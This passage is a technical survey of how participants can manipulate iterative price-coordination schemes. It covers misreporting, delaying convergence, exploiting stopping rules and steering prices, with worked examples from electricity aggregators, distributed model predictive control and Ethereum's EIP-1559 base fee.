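Almost any steady misreport matches what an honest component with some other cost function would send. An honest price-taker with a smooth convex cost $v$ requests the amount $z$ at which its marginal saving, $-v'(z)$, equals the price. Conversely, for any demand rule that falls smoothly as the price rises, we can construct a cost function by setting $-v'(z)$ equal to the price at which demand is $z$. This function is convex, and an honest component with that cost would send the same reports in every round. The coordinator therefore can't use reports that fall as the price rises to refute a claim of honesty, however many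 it collects.

Even a report of 1/3 at every price could come from an honest component, if components can have physical limits. A component with a cost of $(z-1)^2$ and equipment that can use at most 1/3 of a unit would ask for 1/3 at any price up to 4/3. A constant report of 1 likewise resembles the demand of a component for which any shortfall is ruinous. Claims about equipment are easier to test than claims about cost, since a single past reading of resource use above 1/3 would disprove the limit.

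Zhong and Angeli raise the same point against distributed algorithms that filter out suspicious messages to protect the result from malicious nodes. An agent that swaps its cost function for another plausible one, and then follows the algorithm exactly, passes these filters as a regular participant. Zhong and Angeli therefore try to remove the motive for the swap instead of detecting it.

Overriding a report on suspicion of manipulation can do as much harm as the manipulation. If component 1's true cost is $(z-1)^2$, its report of 1/3 raises the total resource cost by 1/18, and imposing equal shares recovers that amount. If its true cost is $(z-\tfrac{2}{3})^2$, then 1/3 and 2/3 are the efficient shares, and imposing equal ones raises the total cost from 8/36 to 10/36, also a loss of 1/18. Because the two losses are equal and the report is the same in both cases, a coordinator that aims to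 minimize total cost in this example should override the report only if it thinks manipulation is more likely than not.

It isn't obvious that component 1 has lied. When the report is binding, "1/3" accurately states what the component will take. It is false only as an answer to the procedure's question, which is how much the component would take if the price were fixed at 2/3. The true answer is 2/3. A large buyer in an ordinary market who buys less to keep the price down is exercising market power, and few people would call that lying. The charge of lying is stronger when the component has agreed to the procedure, or when its designers built it to act as a price-taker. A component that reports 0 and then uses 1 is a clearer case, because its metered use doesn't match its report.

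### Withholding solar power

A meter records what a component delivered or used, but not what it could have delivered or wanted to use. *Opportunities for Price Manipulation by Aggregators in Electricity Markets* (Azizan Ruhi, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2017) studies how much money aggregators, companies that manage rooftop solar panels for many households, can make from this gap. A grid operator can see a conventional power station's repair schedule, but it can't verify, even afterwards, how much sunlight was available to thousands of roofs. An aggregator can therefore curtail its output, or switch some of it off, and the operator can't tell this apart from the effect of cloud.

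In the model, the operator repeatedly solves an optimisation problem that minimises the cost of meeting demand within the limits of the power lines. It derives a price for each location from the Lagrange multipliers, so these are shadow prices in the same sense as in the two-component example. The aggregator chooses how much to curtail at each of its locations. If $p_i$ is the power available at location $i$, $\alpha_i$ the amount curtailed and $\lambda_i(\alpha)$ the resulting price, its extra profit is

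$$\sum_i \big[\lambda_i(\alpha)(p_i - \alpha_i) - \lambda_i(0)\,p_i\big].$$

Solar power costs nothing extra to generate, so curtailing it is profitable only if the price of the remaining power rises enough to offset the lost sales. The aggregator also pays no penalty for curtailing, because in many markets renewable generators can sell at the real-time price without committing in advance.

In a worked example with six locations, an aggregator has 375.2 megawatts available at one of them and withholds 0.15 megawatts. That changes which of the operator's constraints bind, and the local price rises from \$20.0 to \$25.8 per megawatt-hour. The aggregator gives up power worth \$3 an hour at the old price and earns \$2,172 an hour more, an increase of 29%. The price at another location, where the aggregator owns nothing, rises from \$28.7 to \$30.6.

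Azizan Ruhi and colleagues relate this profit to a measure of market power, the percentage rise in price divided by the percentage of output withheld. Withholding can be profitable only if this ratio is above 1. It is about 725 in the six-location example. The corresponding ratio for a steady report in the two-component example is 1, because the price is always twice component 1's report. In the electricity model, the price stays flat until a constraint starts or stops binding and then jumps, so a tiny cut in output in the right place can change the price a lot.

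The simulations also covered three standard test networks with 14, 30 and 57 locations. The aggregator had 10 megawatts at each location it owned and could withhold at most 1% of it. Its profit was often more than 25% higher than without curtailment, and the extra profit usually grew as it acquired more locations. Prices sometimes moved by tens of dollars per megawatt-hour. However, these results depend on conditions that favour the aggregator. Azizan Ruhi and colleagues raised demand until some lines were congested, because there is little to manipulate without congestion, and assumed that the aggregator knows the whole network and its current state. They also modelled only one strategic aggregator.

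Finding the best curtailment is hard in general. The aggregator's optimisation problem contains the operator's, and even a simpler version in which everything is linear is NP-hard to approximate within any constant factor. Two cases are tractable. An aggregator with a single location can find the exact optimum in a reasonable time on any network, because the price there never falls as it withholds more and the best amount always lies at the edge of a jump in price. For networks without loops, Azizan Ruhi and colleagues give an algorithm that gets as close to the optimum as desired. Its running time grows in proportion to the number of locations, but halving the permitted error can multiply that time by as much as 512.

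These exceptions matter because most small solar installations are connected to local distribution grids, which usually have no loops. Computational difficulty would therefore give little protection where aggregators are likely to operate. A regulator can run the same algorithm to estimate how much an aggregator could gain by withholding, but can't use it to tell whether the aggregator is doing so. Azizan Ruhi and colleagues describe withholding as perfectly legal, unlike a cyber-attack that achieves a similar effect by falsifying the grid's measurements.

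### False answers to a sequence of prices

The solar aggregator influences a price that the operator computes in a single step. In Jacquot's scheme for coordinating household consumption, the operator finds prices over many rounds. An aggregator can similarly exploit those rounds by answering each price announcement as though it had a different cost function or tighter limits on its consumption. The process still converges, but to prices that suit the aggregator better.

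The aggregator must then consume what it has agreed to. The operator measures actual consumption and can tax any departure heavily enough to deter it, so the final report is binding. The aggregator can therefore understate its flexibility by reporting limits that fall inside its true ones, but if it overstates its flexibility, it could end up committed to a pattern of consumption that it can't carry out.

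Jacquot's example has two periods and one aggregator, which prefers to consume 1.5 in each period. Its true limit in one period is also 1.5. By acting as though that limit were 1.0, it lowers its total cost from −15.13 to −15.47. The totals are negative because they leave out a constant of 45. A calculation that ignores line losses reproduces the gain of 0.34. An honest aggregator would consume 1.125 in that period at a price of 7.5, while the dishonest one consumes 1.0 at a price of 7. Its bill falls by 1.44, and its cost of consuming less than it prefers rises by 1.09.

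The aggregator has no rivals in this example, but it can still move the price because the operator's cost of supplying power rises with consumption. A false limit of 1/3 in the other period, when power is more expensive, would save more than the false limit of 1.0, about 0.83 by the same calculation. In either case, the aggregator consumes exactly what it agreed to, so the operator's measurements match the agreement and the tax never applies.

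## Delaying convergence and exploiting the stopping rule

A component that misreports consistently gains however long the coordinator keeps adjusting the price, because the misreport changes where the price settles. But the coordinator can't adjust the price forever, so it needs a rule for when to stop and another for what each component gets if the reports don't yet fit the capacity. A component that knows these rules may gain by keeping the price from settling until the coordinator stops.

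### Delay, sabotage and steady misreports

A component delays convergence when it sends reports that keep the price from settling before the process stops, because it prefers the terms it will get when the process stops. A saboteur also keeps the price from settling, but it wants the process to produce nothing usable. In *Catching Cheats*, Perez-Diaz, Gerding and McGroarty write that earlier research on attacks against ADMM mostly concerns sabotage, in which a hostile participant injects random noise and the run never converges. They argue that noise is of little use to a self-interested participant, which usually wants the process to end in its favour.

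If the coordinator unexpectedly added more rounds, a component that steadily misreports 1/3 would keep its saving, because the price has already settled at the component's target. A component that relies on delay would lose its saving unless it could hold the price down again.

Delay works only if something ends the process before it converges. Programmers often cap the number of rounds so that a run can't go on forever, and some processes have an external deadline. The electricity market that Perez-Diaz and colleagues study usually closes at noon for all 24 hours of the following day. Buyers still negotiating at noon must bid on whatever terms they have reached, or bid separately.

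The component must also do better from the interruption than from convergence, which may happen if the coordinator falls back on a generous default. Suppose the coordinator in the two-component example gave component 1 a free share $d$ whenever the process failed to converge. Component 1's cost would then be $(1-d)^2$, which is below the honest net cost of 3/4 for any $d$ above about 0.134. A free seventh of the capacity would therefore leave component 1 better off than half of it at the full price.

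A low starting price has a similar effect. If the coordinator allocates in every round, delaying convergence prolongs the low-price rounds and becomes a form of price steering. If it allocates only at the end, the component needs the price to be low only in the last round.

### Waiting for the last round

This calculation extends the two-component example and doesn't come from a published source. The price starts at 0, the step size is 1/2, and the coordinator always stops after four rounds. It then charges the last announced price and, if the last reports exceed the capacity, divides the capacity equally. Component 2 takes prices as given. Component 1 reports 0 until the last round and then asks for a full unit.

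| Round | Price | Report of component 1 | Report of component 2 | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At a price of 0, component 2 requests the whole capacity, so there is no excess demand and the price stays there as long as component 1 requests nothing. In round 4 the two reports add up to 2, and each component gets 1/2 at a price of 0. Component 1's net cost is 1/4, compared with 3/4 at the honest fixed point and 2/3 with its best steady misreport.

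Component 1 gives up nothing in the first three rounds, because only its last report fixes its share, and that report comes too late to affect the price. Component 2 gains as much as component 1, and the coordinator loses its entire revenue of 1. The total resource cost stays at 1/2, but only because the components are identical and an equal split is efficient.

More rounds don't help the coordinator. An honest run that stops after four rounds leaves component 1 with a net cost of 0.6875, because the price has only reached 0.875, so the delay saves component 1 about 0.44. With ten rounds, the honest price gets closer to 1 and the saving rises to almost 0.5.

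Starting from a high price helps only in short runs. If the price starts at 2 and component 1 reports 0, the price falls by 25% in each round. By the tenth round it is 0.15, and component 1 can obtain half the capacity at a net cost of 0.325.

The coordinator could also update the price once more after the last reports and charge the new price. Component 1 would then do best to ask for 1/2 in the last round. That would produce a price of 1/4 and a net cost of 3/8, still half its net cost under honest reporting. Bidders in auctions can also hold back until the end, so many auctioneers use activity rules, which limit how much a bidder can ask for late if it asked for little early.

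### Stopping only when the reports fit

The plan in the table fails if the coordinator stops as soon as reported demand equals capacity. That happens in round 1, when component 1 is requesting nothing, so it gets nothing and bears a cost of 1.

Under this rule, no sequence of reports does better for component 1 than its steady misreport of 1/3, which gives it a cost of 2/3. The process ends only when the reports clear the market, and no market-clearing outcome gives it a lower cost. Its saving is therefore at most 1/12, compared with about 0.44 under the four-round cap.

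In practice the coordinator has to accept a small mismatch, and component 1 can exploit that too. Suppose the process stops once total demand is within 0.1 of capacity. Component 1 can report 0.8, 0.467 and 0.367 in successive rounds. The price rises from 0 to 0.4 to 0.533, and the process stops in the third round because demand exceeds capacity by exactly 0.1. Component 1's net cost is 0.597, the same as when it could use 0.1 more than it reported, because in both cases it takes 0.1 more than the price allows for. With a tolerance of 0.01, its lowest possible net cost is 0.660, barely below 2/3.

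In this case the component gains by making the process stop early. *Detecting Shared Data Manipulation in Distributed Optimization Algorithms* (Alkhraijah, Harris and colleagues, 2023) describes the same tactic in power networks that several operators manage jointly through ADMM. One simulated attacker models how its neighbours will respond and brings the run to agreement at a point it prefers within two iterations.

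The stopping rule's effectiveness depends on the quantity the coordinator measures as well as the tolerance. A common test checks whether the price has stopped moving, but with a step size of 0.1, an excess of 0.1 changes the price by only 0.01. If the step size shrinks each round, as in the schedule 1, 1/2, 1/3, ..., the price barely moves in late rounds even when demand is far from capacity. In round 100, an excess as large as the whole capacity would change the price by only 0.01. Testing excess demand instead avoids this problem.

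More seriously, if the stopping rule has no cap, any single component can prevent the process from ending. Component 1 only has to keep its reports away from the amount that would clear the market. A broken component can have the same effect. The 2024 paper *A Fault-Tolerant Distributed Termination Method for Distributed Optimization Algorithms* treats termination under faults as a separate problem.

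So the coordinator probably needs a cap after all, and a default that no component would choose to trigger. A default that gives everyone nothing would remove component 1's motive to delay, since its cost would be 1. But component 2 would also bear a cost of 1 whenever component 1 failed to settle, even if component 2 had been honest. A harsh default deters delay for gain but makes sabotage more damaging. Which effect matters more depends on whether the coordinator expects components that try to save money or ones that may be hostile or unreliable.

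### Attacks on electric-vehicle aggregators

Perez-Diaz and colleagues ran the most detailed experiments on these questions. They simulated aggregators that buy electricity for large fleets of electric cars. The market price for each hour of the next day rises with the total amount bought, so aggregators that all buy in the cheapest hours make those hours more expensive for one another. To avoid this, they plan their purchases jointly, using a form of ADMM.

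In this form, every aggregator proposes a schedule of purchases for itself and all its rivals, although it knows only its own customers' needs. A shared calculation averages the proposals, with a correction for past disagreement, and every aggregator receives the result. Each then solves its problem again, with a penalty for departing from the average. The multipliers put a price on disagreement between the proposals, while the electricity prices come from the market. This setting differs from one in which a coordinator raises a price until demand fits a capacity, but it has the same kind of stopping rule. The process stops when the individual proposals are close enough to the average and the average has changed little enough since the last round.

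Because each aggregator proposes schedules for its rivals, it can try to push them out of the hours it wants. Perez-Diaz and colleagues tested several ways of doing so:

- In a Shift attack, the attacker takes the schedule it would honestly have proposed for a rival and moves the first half of it one, two or three hours earlier.
- A Proportional attack scales the rival's schedule down by a fixed fraction, between about a sixth and five sixths. The rival still insists on enough electricity for its customers, so the effect is to spread its purchases over more hours.
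- In a Freeze attack, the attacker proposes for itself, in every round, the schedule it would choose if it had no rivals.

They combined Freeze with each of the other two attacks, and ran versions aimed at one rival and at all rivals. In one example with three aggregators, a Shift attack by one hour against both rivals drove them out of the 3 a.m. slot. The attacker bought more at 3 a.m. and less at 5 and 6 a.m., when prices were higher.

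The main tests had three or four aggregators, each serving 150,000 cars. The cars arrived in the evening and left the next morning, with travel times based on a Spanish survey. Prices came from the Spanish day-ahead market, and the results are averages over the first ten days of November 2016.

| Attack | Attacker's cost after 50 rounds | Did the process converge? |
|---|---|---|
| Shift, with or without Freeze | Much lower | Rarely |
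| Proportional, three aggregators | Lower | Usually |
| Proportional, four aggregators | Higher, as was everyone else's | The attack destabilised it |
| Freeze with Proportional | Lower | Almost always |

Freeze combined with Proportional was the most dependable attack, since it lowered the attacker's cost at every strength tested and with both group sizes. Perez-Diaz and colleagues estimate that even a 1% saving would be worth hundreds of thousands of euros a year to an aggregator of this size. The Proportional attack alone was riskier, because an attacker that had saved money with it against two rivals would have raised its own costs by using it against three.

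### What the savings at round 50 mean

Perez-Diaz and colleagues calculated every cost from the joint schedule after 50 rounds, whether or not the process had converged. This makes little difference for Freeze with Proportional, because the process nearly always converged, so the saving comes from a schedule that all the aggregators had agreed on. A steady misreport produces the same sort of gain.

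The large savings from Shift are harder to interpret. In most of those runs, the aggregators were still proposing incompatible schedules at round 50, and the costs were calculated from an average they hadn't agreed to. That average might not include enough electricity for every fleet. The cost formula counts only what an aggregator buys, so part of an apparent saving could come from electricity that the attacker would still have to buy elsewhere.

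Perez-Diaz and colleagues conclude that the failure to converge limits the practical use of Shift. That is right if the aggregators submit a joint bid only after they agree, because a Shift attacker would then usually end up bidding alone and lose the benefits of coordination. But if they submit whatever schedule they have after 50 rounds, failure to converge is no obstacle to the attacker, and Shift might be the most profitable attack. The noon deadline gives the aggregators a reason to adopt the second rule. As in the two-component example, the stopping rule determines whether a component does better by delaying or by misreporting steadily.

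The limit on rounds is also a little tight. Without an attack, the process took around 50 rounds to converge with two aggregators and around 80 with ten. Perez-Diaz and colleagues state that 50 rounds were enough wherever an attack allowed convergence. Still, a cap chosen for a small group could cut off honest runs after more members join. If this happens often, the coordinator will find it harder to treat an unfinished run as a sign of deliberate delay.

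None of the attackers tried to delay convergence, and the lack of convergence in the Shift runs was a side effect. Each attacker used one attack at one strength in every round, without reacting to what the others did. The experiments therefore don't show how much an aggregator could gain by planning for the cut-off. Perez-Diaz and colleagues expect that an attacker that watched the run and adjusted its proposals would save more and converge more often, but they left such attacks to future work.

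### Attackers that respond to the run

Some later studies have taken up that suggestion. Alkhraijah and colleagues simulate the attacker that produces agreement in two iterations, as well as attackers that correct their messages in response to their neighbours' latest ones. In *Targeted Algorithmic Purpose-Driven Cyber Attacks in Distributed Multi-Agent Optimization*, Fakouri Fard and Liu (2025) prove that a participant can pursue a private goal without preventing convergence. The participant adds the slope of that goal to its updates, and the process settles where it would if the goal had been part of the shared objective from the start. In one variant, the attacker behaves honestly until the run looks converged, which gives it an estimate of the honest outcome, and then begins to interfere. An operator who runs extra rounds to improve accuracy would give such an attacker more time.

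Fakouri Fard and Liu also bound how far an attack of this kind can move the final allocation. The bound is the slope of the private goal along changes that respect the shared constraints, divided by a measure of how sharply the shared objective curves. In the two-component example, component 1 can produce its best steady misreport by adding $\tfrac{2}{3}z_1$ to its true cost. The theorem allows the pair of shares to move by at most 0.236, which is exactly the distance from (1/2, 1/2) to (1/3, 2/3). The bound applies only to the allocation at convergence, not to payments or runs that stop early. In the four-round example, the shares were equal, as in the honest outcome, but component 1 paid nothing for its half.

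### Controllers that can't wait

Deadlines are built into model predictive control, a method in which a controller plans several steps ahead, carries out only the first step and then plans again. When several controllers share a resource, such as the heating power in a building, they have to renegotiate their shares at every step. *Detection and Mitigation of Corrupted Information in Distributed Model Predictive Control* (Nogueira, Bourdais and Guéguen, 2022) lists the manipulations that earlier papers found in such negotiations, including those based on dual decomposition. A controller can exaggerate its whole cost function, claim a false target or false limits, or apply a different control from the one it agreed to.

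Nogueira and colleagues' own scheme reverses the usual messages. The coordinator proposes a quantity for each controller, and each replies with the value it places on a little more of the resource. They interpret this value as the controller's dissatisfaction. The coordinator then moves resources towards controllers with above-average dissatisfaction until all the replies are equal. In a test with four controllers, one multiplied its true replies by a constant. A constant above 1 lowered its own cost and raised the others', but for some values of the constant the negotiation didn't converge.

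A direct calculation for the two-component example shows how this could matter at a deadline. Suppose nobody pays, and the coordinator starts from equal shares and uses a step size of 1/2. If component 1 multiplies its replies by 2, the negotiation converges and gives it 2/3 of the capacity. If it multiplies them by 3, its share alternates forever between 1/2 and 1. A coordinator that waited for convergence would never allocate anything. One that had to act after a fixed number of updates would give component 1 its honest share of 1/2 if that number was even, and the entire capacity if it was odd. With such a deadline, component 1 could exaggerate threefold and never do worse than by being honest.

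Nogueira and colleagues assume that a controller's lie stays the same throughout a negotiation, so their analysis doesn't cover a controller that changes its replies as the deadline approaches. Their published procedure repeats until the proposed shares almost stop changing, with no cap on the number of rounds. A working controller would need a cap, because the building has to be heated in the meantime.

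Even a defence can affect how long a run takes. *An Adaptive Cyber-Resilient Framework for P2P Energy Trading under Optimal Stealthy Attacks* (2026) proposes a version of ADMM that raises the penalty for disagreement when a message looks suspicious, and replaces a message it classifies as an attack with the sender's last trusted one. The replacement would defeat the last-round plan if the detector caught it, because component 1's earlier report of 0 would be used instead. The higher penalty is riskier, because too high a penalty makes convergence very slow in the scheme of Perez-Diaz and colleagues. If the same is true in energy trading, a participant might be able to delay convergence just by sending messages that look suspicious.

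## Steering prices while resources are being allocated

If the coordinator allocates resources and charges for them in every round, a component can accept a worse result in one round to get better prices in later ones. This is called price steering. Unlike delaying convergence, it can benefit the component even if the process continues until the price settles.

### What a one-round sacrifice earns

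Suppose the price in the two-component example has reached its honest fixed point of 1. The step size is 1/2, and each component pays for what it uses in every round, at a net cost of 3/4. In one round, component 1 requests 1/4 of a unit instead of 1/2, then goes back to behaving as a price-taker. Direct calculation gives the following costs.

| Round | Price | Use of component 1 | Net cost of component 1 | Difference from 3/4 |
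|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.8125 | +0.0625 |
| 2 | 0.875 | 0.5625 | 0.6836 | −0.0664 |
| 3 | 0.9375 | 0.5313 | 0.7178 | −0.0322 |
| 4 | 0.9688 | 0.5156 | 0.7341 | −0.0159 |
| All later rounds | Rises to 1 | Falls to 0.5 | Rises to 0.75 | −0.0157 in total |

Component 1 gives up 0.0625 and gets back 0.130, for a net gain of about 0.068. Component 2 also saves 0.130, without giving anything up.

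If component 1 makes a cut of $\delta$, it loses only $\delta^2$ in the same round and later gains about $\delta/2$. A small enough cut therefore benefits any component that gives the future any weight. Even if each round counted for only a tenth as much as the one before, a cut of 0.02 would be worth making.

A component that repeated the cut in every round would be misreporting steadily. With a step size of 1/2, steering can't beat the best steady misreport in the long run. Steering matters more when a component can't misreport steadily, for instance because it can report only in some rounds.

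### Direct and indirect effects

Dai and colleagues separate two effects of a misreport. In their model, the coordinator allocates one indivisible resource in each round. Agent $i$ reports a value $u_i$ and would consume an amount $c_i$ of a budget that must last for all rounds. The coordinator picks the agent with the highest $u_i - \lambda c_i$, the reported value minus consumption times the shadow price $\lambda$, and then updates $\lambda$ based on the winner's consumption.

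A misreport can directly change who gets the resource today. A different winner consumes a different amount, so the misreport can also indirectly change the next shadow price and, through it, every later allocation and payment.

A suitable payment can remove the gain from the direct effect. Suppose the winner pays

$$\lambda c_i + \max_{j\neq i}\,(u_j - \lambda c_j),$$

the shadow cost of its own consumption plus the best net report among the others. Its own report decides whether it wins but not how much it pays. If its true value is $v_i$, winning leaves it better off exactly when $v_i - \lambda c_i$ exceeds the best net report of the others, and an honest report makes it win in exactly those cases. Overstating its value could only win it rounds that cost more than they are worth, and understating could only lose it rounds worth winning.

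This argument treats $\lambda$ as given, but a report made in the current round can change $\lambda$ in the next. An agent that loses a round worth winning may recover the loss through a lower price later. The coordinator can't easily charge the agent for this effect in the current round, because it depends on reports that nobody has sent yet. In the table above, component 1's cut has a direct effect, a loss of 0.0625, and an indirect effect, a gain of 0.130. The posted price already makes honesty optimal within each round, so a payment that did only that would change nothing.

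Dai and colleagues tested one-round payments on simulated agents that learned by trial and error how to report, over 1,000 games of 1,000 rounds each. One agent drew on one budget and all the others on a second. An agent could under-report to shift consumption to the other budget, which raised that budget's shadow price and gave the agent an advantage in later rounds.

| | Rank correlation of reports with true values | Rounds in which misreports didn't change the allocation | Total value, as a share of the best possible in hindsight |
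|---|---|---|---|
| No payments | 0.008 | 35.3% | 80.5% |
| One-round payments | 0.304 | 45.9% | 92.6% |
| Full mechanism, which also limits the indirect effect | 0.341 | 53.5% | 89.3% |

Adding payments was associated with most of the improvement, although the first two versions also use different price-update formulas. Limiting the indirect effect made reports somewhat more truthful, but in this test the extra safeguards reduced total value more than steering did, because they slow price changes and sometimes misallocate resources by design.

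That result may not carry over to more patient agents. The agents in the experiment gave each round 0.9 times the weight of the previous one, so a gain fifty rounds away counted for about half a per cent of its value. Their reports also stayed far from truthful under a mechanism designed to make honesty nearly optimal, so some of the remaining dishonesty under one-round payments is probably learning error rather than steering.

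### Ethereum's base fee

Ethereum, a blockchain on which users pay to have transactions recorded and programs run, has used a price-update rule since August 2021. It measures computing work in units called gas and adds transactions in blocks. A rule called EIP-1559 (from Ethereum Improvement Proposal 1559) sets a price per unit of gas for each block, the base fee. If block $i$ has base fee $b_i$ and uses $s_i$ units of gas, and the target is $s^*$ units per block, then

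$$b_{i+1} = b_i\left(1 + \frac{1}{8}\cdot\frac{s_i - s^*}{s^*}\right).$$

A block can hold at most twice the target, so the fee rises by 12.5% after a full block and falls by 12.5% after an empty one. Ethereum's current rule still uses the original proposal's factor of 1/8 (Berger, Felten and Fritsch, 2026, *The Economic Security of Exponential EIP-1559*).

The target corresponds to the capacity in the two-component example, the block size corresponds to total demand, and 1/8 corresponds to the step size. Here, though, the price changes by a percentage instead of a fixed amount.

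Users' demand enters the formula only through a proposer, which decides which waiting transactions to include in a block. Ethereum chooses the proposer for each block at random, with a probability proportional to the currency it has locked up as a stake. (Some papers say "miner", the term from an earlier design that used computing power instead of stakes.) The proposer can make demand look low by leaving transactions out, so it is the component that could steer the price.

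The protocol burns, or destroys, the base fee, so the proposer earns only the tip that each user adds. A user sets a maximum tip and a cap on the total price per unit. With a cap of 104, a user can afford a tip of 4 when the base fee is 100, but 16.5 when it is 87.5. A lower base fee lets proposers and users share money that the protocol would otherwise have burned.

The cost falls partly on people who hold Ethereum's currency, ether. Roughgarden (2020), in *Transaction Fee Mechanism Design for the Ethereum Blockchain*, compares burning the base fee to a refund to all holders, because it makes the remaining ether scarcer. The base fee is burned because proposers who kept it could privately return part of it to users, making the official price meaningless. But burning also means that a proposer loses nothing when base-fee revenue falls.

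### Proposing an empty block

In *Base Fee Manipulation In Ethereum's EIP-1559 Transaction Fee Mechanism*, Azouvi, Goren and colleagues (2023) analyse a strategy for a proposer X that expects to propose a share $p$ of all blocks. They assume that demand is steady, the base fee has settled at $b^*$, and the usual tip is $\varepsilon$.

1. When X's turn comes after another proposer's block, X proposes an empty block. It earns no tips, and the base fee falls by 1/8.
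2. If X also gets the next block, it fills that one exactly to the target. The base fee stays at its lower level, and users pay X a higher tip.
3. X continues in this way until another proposer gets a turn.

Users cooperate because X gives them a discount equal to a share $\alpha$ of the ordinary tip. With a base fee of 100, a tip of 4 and $\alpha = 0.5$, a user normally pays 104 per unit of gas. After the empty block, the base fee is 87.5 and the user pays 102, so X collects 14.5 instead of 4.

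The gamble is whether X gets the next block. An honest proposer that has just got a turn can expect $1/(1-p)$ blocks in a row, counting the current one, and earns $\varepsilon$ per unit of gas in each. The manipulating proposer earns nothing in the first block. With probability $p$ it gets another, and it can then expect $1/(1-p)$ blocks at the higher tip. Writing $\phi$ for the factor 1/8, the strategy beats honesty when

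$$\frac{p\,\big(\phi b^* + (1-\alpha)\varepsilon\big)}{1-p} > \frac{\varepsilon}{1-p}, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p > \frac{\varepsilon}{\phi b^* + (1-\alpha)\varepsilon}.$$

This is Theorem 1 of Azouvi and colleagues. With a tip of 1/25 of the base fee and $\alpha = 0.5$, the threshold is $0.04/0.145$, or about 28%. A proposer with 30% of the blocks would earn almost 9% more in tips than if it were honest, although 70% of its empty blocks would earn it nothing.

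The threshold is very sensitive to the size of tips:

| Usual tip, as a share of the base fee | X keeps the whole gain ($\alpha = 0$) | $\alpha = 0.5$ | Users keep the whole ordinary tip ($\alpha = 1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 14% | 15% | 16% |
| 1/25 | 24% | 28% | 32% |
| 1/10 | 44% | 57% | 80% |
| 1/5 | 62% | 89% | Never profitable |

Azouvi and colleagues describe the danger as an attack by a 20% minority. At $\alpha = 0.5$, this corresponds to a tip of about 1/36 of the base fee. When tips are a tenth of the base fee, X needs more than half of all blocks for the attack.

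In the two-component example, a small enough cut is always worthwhile, but X can't avoid the threshold by dropping only a few transactions, because it loses a full tip on each one. Dropping half as many transactions halves both its loss and the fall in the base fee, so without the discount the threshold stays the same.

The strategy also fails unless users raise their tips. If they all kept their maximum tip at 4, X would still earn 4 per unit in its later blocks, and the empty block would be a pure loss. X has some leverage because the lower base fee attracts more transactions while X still fills its block only to the target. Users who respond quickly can outbid those who don't, but they must first notice what X is doing and work out a new tip, which is the sort of calculation EIP-1559 was meant to spare them.

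Azouvi and colleagues also assume that honest proposers restore the base fee completely before X's next turn, which makes the manipulation look less profitable for X. With Roughgarden's illustrative demand curve, a 12.5% cut in the fee increases demand for gas by only 17.5%. The next honest block would then raise the fee by about 2%, and half of the reduction would remain after four honest blocks. X could get another turn in that time and profit again without proposing another empty block.

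### When a second proposer joins

EIP-1559 acknowledges that proposers might submit empty blocks to lower the base fee. It argues that this strategy wouldn't be stable, because other proposers would benefit from the lower fee without bearing the cost of lowering it, and so an attacker would need to control more than half of all blocks. Azouvi and colleagues asked what a smaller proposer, Y, would do after another proposer, X, had just lowered the fee.

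Y can fill its block to the maximum, collecting tips from the extra transactions. The base fee then recovers, and Y earns only the ordinary tip if it gets the next block too. Alternatively, Y can stop at the target. It earns less now, but the fee stays low for as long as X and Y between them keep getting turns. Let $R$ be the tip at the lowered fee, 14.5 in the example, and let $\Delta$ be the extra income from a full block as a fraction of the income from a target-sized one. The condition in Theorem 2 for Y to hold back simplifies to

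$$p_Y > \frac{\Delta R}{(1+\Delta)R - \varepsilon}.$$

With $\Delta = 0.2$, Y joins if it has more than about 22% of the blocks. With $\Delta = 0.1$ the threshold is 12%, and with $\Delta = 0.5$ it is 41%. The threshold depends on how much the extra transactions would pay, not on X's share. The proposers don't need to contact each other, because holding back is Y's best response to a low fee that it expects to last.

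Y might also start submitting empty blocks itself, though having an ally makes little difference to whether it does. If X has 30% of the blocks and $\Delta = 0.2$, Y's threshold is about 27% by Theorem 3, compared with 28% if it acted alone.

It makes more difference to X, because X's low-fee period survives Y's turns if Y holds back. A direct calculation in the same model shows that X then profits when $p_X/(1-p_Y)$ exceeds the original 28%. Two proposers with 22% of the blocks each, neither of which could profit alone, could sustain the strategy without an agreement, provided that X correctly predicts how Y will respond, though together they would still control 44% of all blocks.

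### Users who steer the fee

A user can start the same manipulation by paying for it. Azouvi and colleagues consider a user, or a group, whose transactions need $g$ units of gas. The user pays the current proposer slightly more than $s^*\varepsilon$, all the tips it would otherwise earn, to leave its block empty. In the next block the user saves $g\phi b^*$. The bribe pays if

$$\frac{g}{s^*} > \frac{\varepsilon}{\phi b^*},$$

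which is 32% when tips are 1/25 of the base fee. The proposer can have any share of the blocks, however small, but the user must need about a third of a target-sized block, and the other users must be slow to raise their tips.

Users who can wait may not need a bribe to lower the price. Berger and colleagues calculate the cheapest way to use a given amount of gas over a fixed period, under a version of the rule in which the price responds exponentially and can't fall below a floor. Except in extreme cases, the cheapest pattern is to use nothing until the price reaches the floor, then exactly the target for as long as possible, then the maximum in the final rounds. Most of the resulting price rise comes too late to affect the bill, much as in the plan of reporting nothing until the last round.

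For example, suppose the target is 1 unit per round, the maximum is 2, the price starts at a floor of 1, and a group of users wants 12 units over ten rounds. With Ethereum's adjustment rate, using 1.2 units in every round costs 13.46. Using 1 unit in each of the first eight rounds and 2 in each of the last two costs 12.27, close to the minimum possible cost of 12. The calculation treats all users of the chain as one buyer. This is a sensible worst case for a designer who wants to limit total use, but an ordinary user controls only a small part of that use.

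Ordinary users may still gain a little by waiting. According to *On the Welfare of EIP-1559 with Patient Bidders* (2025), researchers have shown that honest bidding is optimal only for impatient users, and patient users may profit by bidding below their true value. The paper suggests that patient users may bid honestly anyway because the future is hard to predict.

### Are proposers myopic?

Roughgarden proves that EIP-1559 is incentive compatible for myopic proposers, those that care only about their net income from the current block. Earlier blocks have already fixed the base fee, so the proposer can affect only its tips and its processing costs. It gives up profit if it leaves out a transaction whose tip exceeds its processing cost. Adding a fake transaction costs the proposer the base fee, which the protocol burns. The most profitable block is therefore the one the protocol prescribes.

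Azouvi and colleagues' model closely follows Roughgarden's but lets the proposer care about later blocks, so the two results are compatible. An empty block always loses the proposer money in the short term, so a myopic proposer would never submit one. Which result applies depends on which model describes real proposers better.

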